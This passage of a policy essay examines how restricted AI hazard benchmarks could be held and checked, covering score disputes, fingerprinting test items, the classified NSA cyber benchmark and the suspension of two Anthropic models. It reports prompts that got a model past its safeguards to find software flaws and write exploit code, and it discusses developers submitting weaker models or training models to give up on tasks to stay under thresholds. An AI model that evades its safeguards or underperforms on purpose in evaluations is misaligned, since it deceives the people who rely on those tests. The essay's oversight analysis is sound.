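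A custodian could settle this kind of dispute with the developer's saved copy of the tested model and a record of the settings. Developers want high scores on mathematics tests but usually want low scores on hazard tests, so an outsider should be suspicious of a low hazard score. If two honest testers get different hazard scores, the custodian should act on the higher one until someone explains the gap, because the lower score may only mean that one team gave up sooner.

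Developers can also make a model look better by choosing which tests to report. V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models by DeepSeek's own figures, but about eight months behind by CAISI's. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private coding test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Contamination of the public test is one possible reason for the wider gap on PortBench, though the two tests also measure different skills.

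Before disputing DeepSeek's claim, CAISI reproduced the company's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, to show that it was running the model properly. It did the same with two public tests for GLM-5.2, but it still found that the model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that the developer recommends. A custodian should try to reproduce the developer's score on a public test for every model. If it can't, its restricted results are probably wrong too.

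Refusals cause other disagreements. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its biology tests, but did very well on the ones they answered. A model that refuses 60% of the questions and gets half of the rest right scores 20% if the tester counts refusals as wrong and 50% if the tester leaves them out. Both scoring methods are legitimate, so the custodian should always publish the refusal rate with the score.

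### Samples, retired items and fingerprints

A public sample lets outsiders see what the items look like and try them on models they can use. Twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, and Epoch AI says reading the logs of models' attempts at them is the best way to understand its test settings. A custodian could publish similar logs for its harmless examples. But the custodian chooses the sample, so its items may be easier or better written than the rest. The sample also leaves out restricted subjects and will soon be in training data.

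Publishing retired items is a stronger check because the custodian has already used them for real scores. Outsiders can correct the answer keys and recalculate old results, but only after the items are retired. They can never do this for restricted biology items, which stay unpublished.

Neither method shows that the custodian published the same items it used. To show this, the custodian can publish a fingerprint of the items, made with the kind of hash function that Bricman proposed for answer keys.

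1. Before testing, the custodian adds a long random string to each item and its key, and hashes them together.
2. It hashes the whole list of those hashes to get one short fingerprint, and publishes this with the date.
3. After the test, it gives a vetted auditor the items and the random strings. The auditor repeats the calculation, and the result will match only if nobody has changed a letter.
4. When it retires an item, it publishes the item, its random string and the list of hashes. Anyone can then confirm that the item was in the original set.

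The random strings prevent the guessing that weakens Bricman's hashed answer keys.

The fingerprint should also cover the marking rules, the number of attempts and how the custodian will calculate the score. The institutes in the 2024 exercise discussed such commitments, known as pre-registration, as a way to reach matching conclusions. CAISI came close with DeepSeek V4 by choosing its tests before seeing the results, but outsiders had to take its word for that. Publishing a dated list of the public tests and a fingerprint of PortBench beforehand would have let them check.

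A matching fingerprint does not show that the answer keys are correct or that the custodian ran every item. A dishonest custodian could also fingerprint ten different sets, run them all and reveal only the one with the result it wanted. To prevent this, the custodian should number its fingerprints and account for each one. It should also fingerprint the transcripts as soon as a run ends, which makes them much harder to edit later.

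The developer can cheat too, by supplying a weaker model than the one it sells. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. After release, the custodian can buy ordinary access to the model and repeat some of the harmless test items. A clearly higher score than in the original test would be a reason to investigate.

### When a second holder is worth the risk

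Secrecy already prevents some replications. In their pilot of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, Ackerman and colleagues tested an open model but withheld its name, because it refused so few dangerous requests that naming it could help an attacker. That decision was reasonable, but it prevents anyone else from repeating the test.

The main objection to independent checks is the added risk of leaks. If each holder had a 2% chance of a serious leak each year (an invented rate), one holder would have about an 18% chance of a leak over ten years, and two would have about a 33% chance between them. At any low rate, a second holder nearly doubles the risk. A second custodian that writes its own restricted items adds a further risk, because two different sets describe more ways to cause harm than two copies of one set.

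Outsiders can do much of the checking without holding a copy of the test items. Reviewers can read a sample on the custodian's premises, and a visiting team can rerun the items on the custodian's machines with its own software and settings. Both carry much less security risk than a second copy, although the visitors must trust the machines. The visiting team should follow a published standard. SecureBio, for example, bases its rules on AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent testing, and has published reports on models separately from their developers.

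Copying the items to a second holder is worth the risk if a leak would do little harm or only temporary harm. For other items, all of the following should be true:

- Somebody will use the score to make an important decision, such as allowing a release, and a plausible error would change that decision.
- The second holder already protects material that is just as dangerous, so it does not need a new site or many newly cleared staff.
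- A visiting team could not do the job, for example because the custodian's own computers are in doubt or its site might have to close.

The second holder also needs access to the models, which UK AISI temporarily lost in 2026. A custodian should secure that access in its agreements with developers before sending the second holder any items.

In the invented set of 480 items, a second holder could have the 340 harmless ones straight away, because a leak would at worst mean writing new ones. It could have the 30 answers about software flaws once the fixes are out, or earlier if it already handles such flaws. The other 110 should normally stay with the custodian, and a visiting team could rerun them there whenever a model's score falls within a few points of a warning line.

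## A working case: the classified US cyber benchmark

The nearest thing to a custodian at the end of 2026 is a classified US programme that measures how well AI models can attack computer systems. President Trump ordered it in June, and the NSA leads it. It covers only cyber ability. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the order, a few officials' remarks and press reports.

### What the order set up

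Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days from June 2 to develop a "classified benchmarking process". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, share the job and must consult NIST and several White House offices.

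A model whose cyber ability is above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure;
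- help choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. A developer that planned to give a model to banks and power companies on March 31 could give the government access on March 1. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying releases.

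Developers cannot refuse the label, although they can refuse to hand over a model. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not use it to challenge a label in court.

Agencies may not use this part of the order to set up mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. But the order does not change their existing legal powers, and ten days after Trump signed it, the government used one of those powers to take two models off the market.

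### How Anthropic's models left the market and came back

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

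The concern turned out to come from Amazon, whose researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same task to eight other models, most of them its own older ones, and that all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic was losing business every day and had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for Amazon or the government to check.

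Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days away. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is an odd word here, because an order four weeks earlier had ruled out preclearance. Sobhan's (2026) *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

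The episode is a good argument for a shared benchmark, which the government did not yet have. The main factual question was whether the trick gave users anything they could not get from other public models. Anthropic and the government took about two weeks to answer it, but a tester who had already run the same tasks on all the leading models could probably have done so in a day or two.

A test of ability would not have fully settled the dispute, which was about Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so they would get the same score with their safeguards off and presumably the same label. The order provides for a test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and does not mention safeguards. Anthropic has since promised the government early access to both its models and their safeguards, but this promise is voluntary and covers only one company. A custodian would need to test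 both capabilities and safeguards and report the results separately.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### From August to December

A White House official said on August 3 that the cyber tests were final but did not immediately explain what they measured or how the government would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The administration had met its own deadline, and talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The administration did not publish the framework.

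On September 9, 28 organisations asked Trump to release it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology headed the list, which ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process worked. They also worried that smaller developers would be at a disadvantage if only the largest companies knew the rules.

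The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference later that summer, "We want access to all the models". He did not name the companies the agency was talking to, or confirm that any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could range from using a model through a company's service to running a copy on government computers. The article could not establish that the pre-release programme was fully operating.

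On December 6, Axios published the strongest claim so far about what the government does with its tests. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models".

That sentence is hard to weigh because the article gives no model, company, date or source for it. "Several" may include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, in which case the sentence adds little, or it may refer to models unknown to the public. It is also unclear from the article whether the classified benchmark played any part. A company might have agreed to hold a model back after a private conversation, which would keep the scheme formally voluntary. But after June every developer knew that the government could shut a model down within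 hours, so a request from the NSA would be hard to refuse.

The article is more specific about encryption, reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break it. The administration asked them to pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story from December 7, reports that all three did. It also reports that the NSA is considering further rules, under which people in the industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA would see important code-breaking findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

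Such rules would go well beyond a benchmark because they would decide who may do a certain kind of research, while a custodian tests models that developers have already trained. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same work.

### How it compares with a good custodian

| Step | What is public | What is not |
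|---|---|---|
| Items | They measure advanced cyber ability | Their number, type and authors |
| Host | Three agencies build the test, and the NSA's director decides | Who holds the items, who runs them and what it costs |
| Running | Up to 30 days' access; no open-weight models | The number of attempts, the tools, the safeguards removed and the developers taking part |
| Security | The order calls for rules on confidentiality and insider risk | The rules themselves, and where the items and the models meet |
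| Disclosure | Agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | The threshold, the scores and the number of models tested |
| Checking | Nothing | Whether anyone outside the agencies has reviewed the tests |

Even if the agencies sorted their items carefully, classifying the whole process makes the tasks harder to publish later. A custodian could release its software-flaw tasks once the flaws are fixed, but someone would first have to declassify them, and the agencies have little reason to do so.

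In terms of skill, the NSA is a strong choice of host. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency able to attack-test top models, and Senator Budd (2026) called the NSA's expertise "world-class" while asking for CAISI to publish again. VandeHei probably overstates the gap, since CAISI has shown that it can test models too, but no civilian body has the NSA's knowledge of how governments break into networks.

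The NSA's neutrality is more doubtful. Defense One cites a *New York Times* report that the agency is already trying out Mythos, partly to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA therefore has its own use for the ability it tests. If it asks a developer to delay a model, the developer cannot tell whether the reason is public safety or the agency's wish for a head start.

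In the encryption case, the NSA warned the public about the newly found weaknesses on December 2, sooner than the companies expected, and published guidance on what to do. An agency that cared only about breaking codes would have wanted to keep the weaknesses secret, so this is some evidence in the NSA's favour, although outsiders cannot know what else it may have kept back.

The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which has been in a legal fight with Anthropic. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to relax limits on military uses of its models, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of that action. There is no evidence that the dispute has affected any test. Still, when one side of a lawsuit decides whether the other side's product is dangerous, the testing needs stronger safeguards than a promise of fairness.

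The American order sets a maximum of 30 days, or about 21 working days, while the EU's code gives outside evaluators at least 20 working days. A developer could therefore offer only a week under the order.

Coverage is a bigger weakness. The scheme is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. The White House has also left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. There is more reason to test these before release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours. The exclusion may be practical, since the most capable open-weight models are Chinese and their makers are unlikely to give the NSA early access. CAISI does assess some of them publicly. But an American developer that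 planned to publish its weights could still skip the classified benchmark, which is the most important test.

The NSA probably has the best physical security of any possible host. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. The order also leaves open whether the tasks go to the developer or the weights go to the NSA. If the weights go to the NSA, it would hold a complete copy of a commercial product that it also wants to use.

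### The case for secrecy

The NSA has good reasons to keep its test items secret. A task modelled on a foreign agency's real attack would reveal to that agency that the US had detected it. Attackers could also use tasks built on unpatched flaws against real systems.

There is also a case for keeping the exact threshold secret. If developers knew that a model became "covered" when it solved 60% of the tasks, a company in a hurry could aim for 58% by submitting a weaker version or training the model to give up on certain kinds of task.

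A public list of covered models could also help thieves by showing them which models are most worth stealing. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' encryption work. Developers are responsible for their own security, and an agency that doubts their defences would not want to publish such a list.

Secrecy can also allow time to prepare public guidance. The companies and the government kept the encryption problem private for months while they worked out what to tell people. When the news came out in December, the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla sped up their move to stronger encryption. If the news had leaked in the summer, people would have been alarmed before any guidance was ready. VandeHei called the handling "smart, proactive thinking".

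These are strong reasons to hide the items, the exact threshold and any unfixed weakness, but much weaker reasons to hide the procedure. A foreign spy would gain nothing from learning how a developer applies, how long a decision takes or how to ask for a second look. Even the label doesn't always need to be secret. OpenAI itself published GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" cyber rating, so attackers already know to try that model.

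The agencies could describe the threshold in words without giving the number. For example, they could say that a covered model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. They could also publish a short notice once a year:

> In 2027 we tested 24 models from seven developers. Nine were over the threshold. Two developers declined to take part. We asked developers to delay three releases, and they agreed each time.

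These invented figures reveal no test item and identify no model. But if the Axios report is right, Congress would learn more about how often the government stops a release from even a notice this short than from the current public record. An annual count is safer than a quarterly one, because readers could easily guess which model the notice referred to in a quarter with little activity.

Developers have the strongest claim to know their models' results, because a company that never learns its model crossed the threshold cannot strengthen the safeguards in response. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and Budd reads it as leaving that choice to the NSA's director. At a minimum, the developer should get the result and a general account of what the model could do.

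### Who could check the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the programme for having the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. Nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch errors.

Honest errors are likely for models near the threshold. Suppose the benchmark has 60 tasks and a model is covered if it solves 30. A model that would solve 45% of such tasks in the long run belongs under the threshold, but it would reach 30 by chance about 26% of the time. If a second team tested it on 60 fresh tasks of the same difficulty, both teams would mislabel it about 7% of the time (0.26 × 0.26). They would disagree about 38% of the time, and the agency could take the disagreement as a sign that the model was close to the threshold. With only one team, the agency would have a single score and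 might never learn that the model was a close case.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and a security engineering center run by MITRE, work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centers do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government checks the security of cloud services before using them.

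It also calls for NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a covered model is valuable to a bank or a security company, and the order sets no criteria for who should get it.

The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks the burden is manageable because the centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. The added time would be harder to manage than the cost. If an assessor took ten of the 21 working days to repeat a test, the NSA would have only 11 left for its own testing. The centers could avoid most of this delay by reviewing the items and the threshold between releases, and repeating a test only when a score falls near the threshold.

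The proposal protects against developers better than against the government. The centers rely on federal sponsors and already work with the agencies whose tests they would review. They could catch a wrong answer key or an unfair setup, but they might be slower to tell the Defense Department that its threshold suited its own purposes. It would help to let them report directly to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members already handle classified material.

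Another set of outside checkers is coming, but they will examine the companies. On September 29, six developers and suppliers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Semafor calls "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

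Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met the task force (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). This order is odd because the companies will choose their auditors before they have agreed on the standards to audit against. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

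An auditor without cleared staff could not read the NSA's results, but it could confirm for a custodian that the model a company submitted for testing is the one it later released. This check requires the company's records and a fingerprint of the model's weights, and does not require access to the classified test items.

### Would it work for biology and chemistry?

The order gives no agency a matching task for biology or chemistry. The government's other route is CAISI, which already runs a private biology test. CAISI also has testing agreements with five developers, The Decoder reports in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center, which would start with biology, is still a proposal.

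Parts of the cyber programme would transfer easily to biology. A fixed period of early access, a way for developers to ask about a model before it is finished, and a named official who has to decide would all be useful. The label would also work, since developers already use thresholds for biological and chemical risk.

Early access would be less useful for biology than for cyber. Trusted partners with early access to a hacking model can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but a hospital with early access to a model that is good at virology can't remove its patients' vulnerability to disease in the same way. The extra time would mainly be useful for improving the model's safeguards, which the developer and its testers could do without partners.

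Marking would be slower because experts would have to read most of the answers. Three or four weeks is enough for a question-and-answer test, but a study in which novices do laboratory work would need a separate schedule, perhaps with an earlier version of the model.

The NSA would be the wrong host for the biological and chemical tests. Its strength is in codes and networks, while the relevant biologists and chemists work at the National Institutes of Health, the national laboratories and universities. Classifying the tests would shut out scientists who are not US citizens. Reuters reports a similar problem in cryptography, where some foreign researchers may have their own work classified and lose access to it.

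Classification also carries a diplomatic risk in biology that it does not carry in cyber. Most countries have signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing such weapons but allows defensive research. A secret government collection of expert-checked answers about the hardest steps in making a pathogen could look to a rival like a weapons programme. If the US built such a collection, it would have a reason to let allied scientists inspect the site and to keep the classified part as small as possible. Chemistry raises the same concern under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
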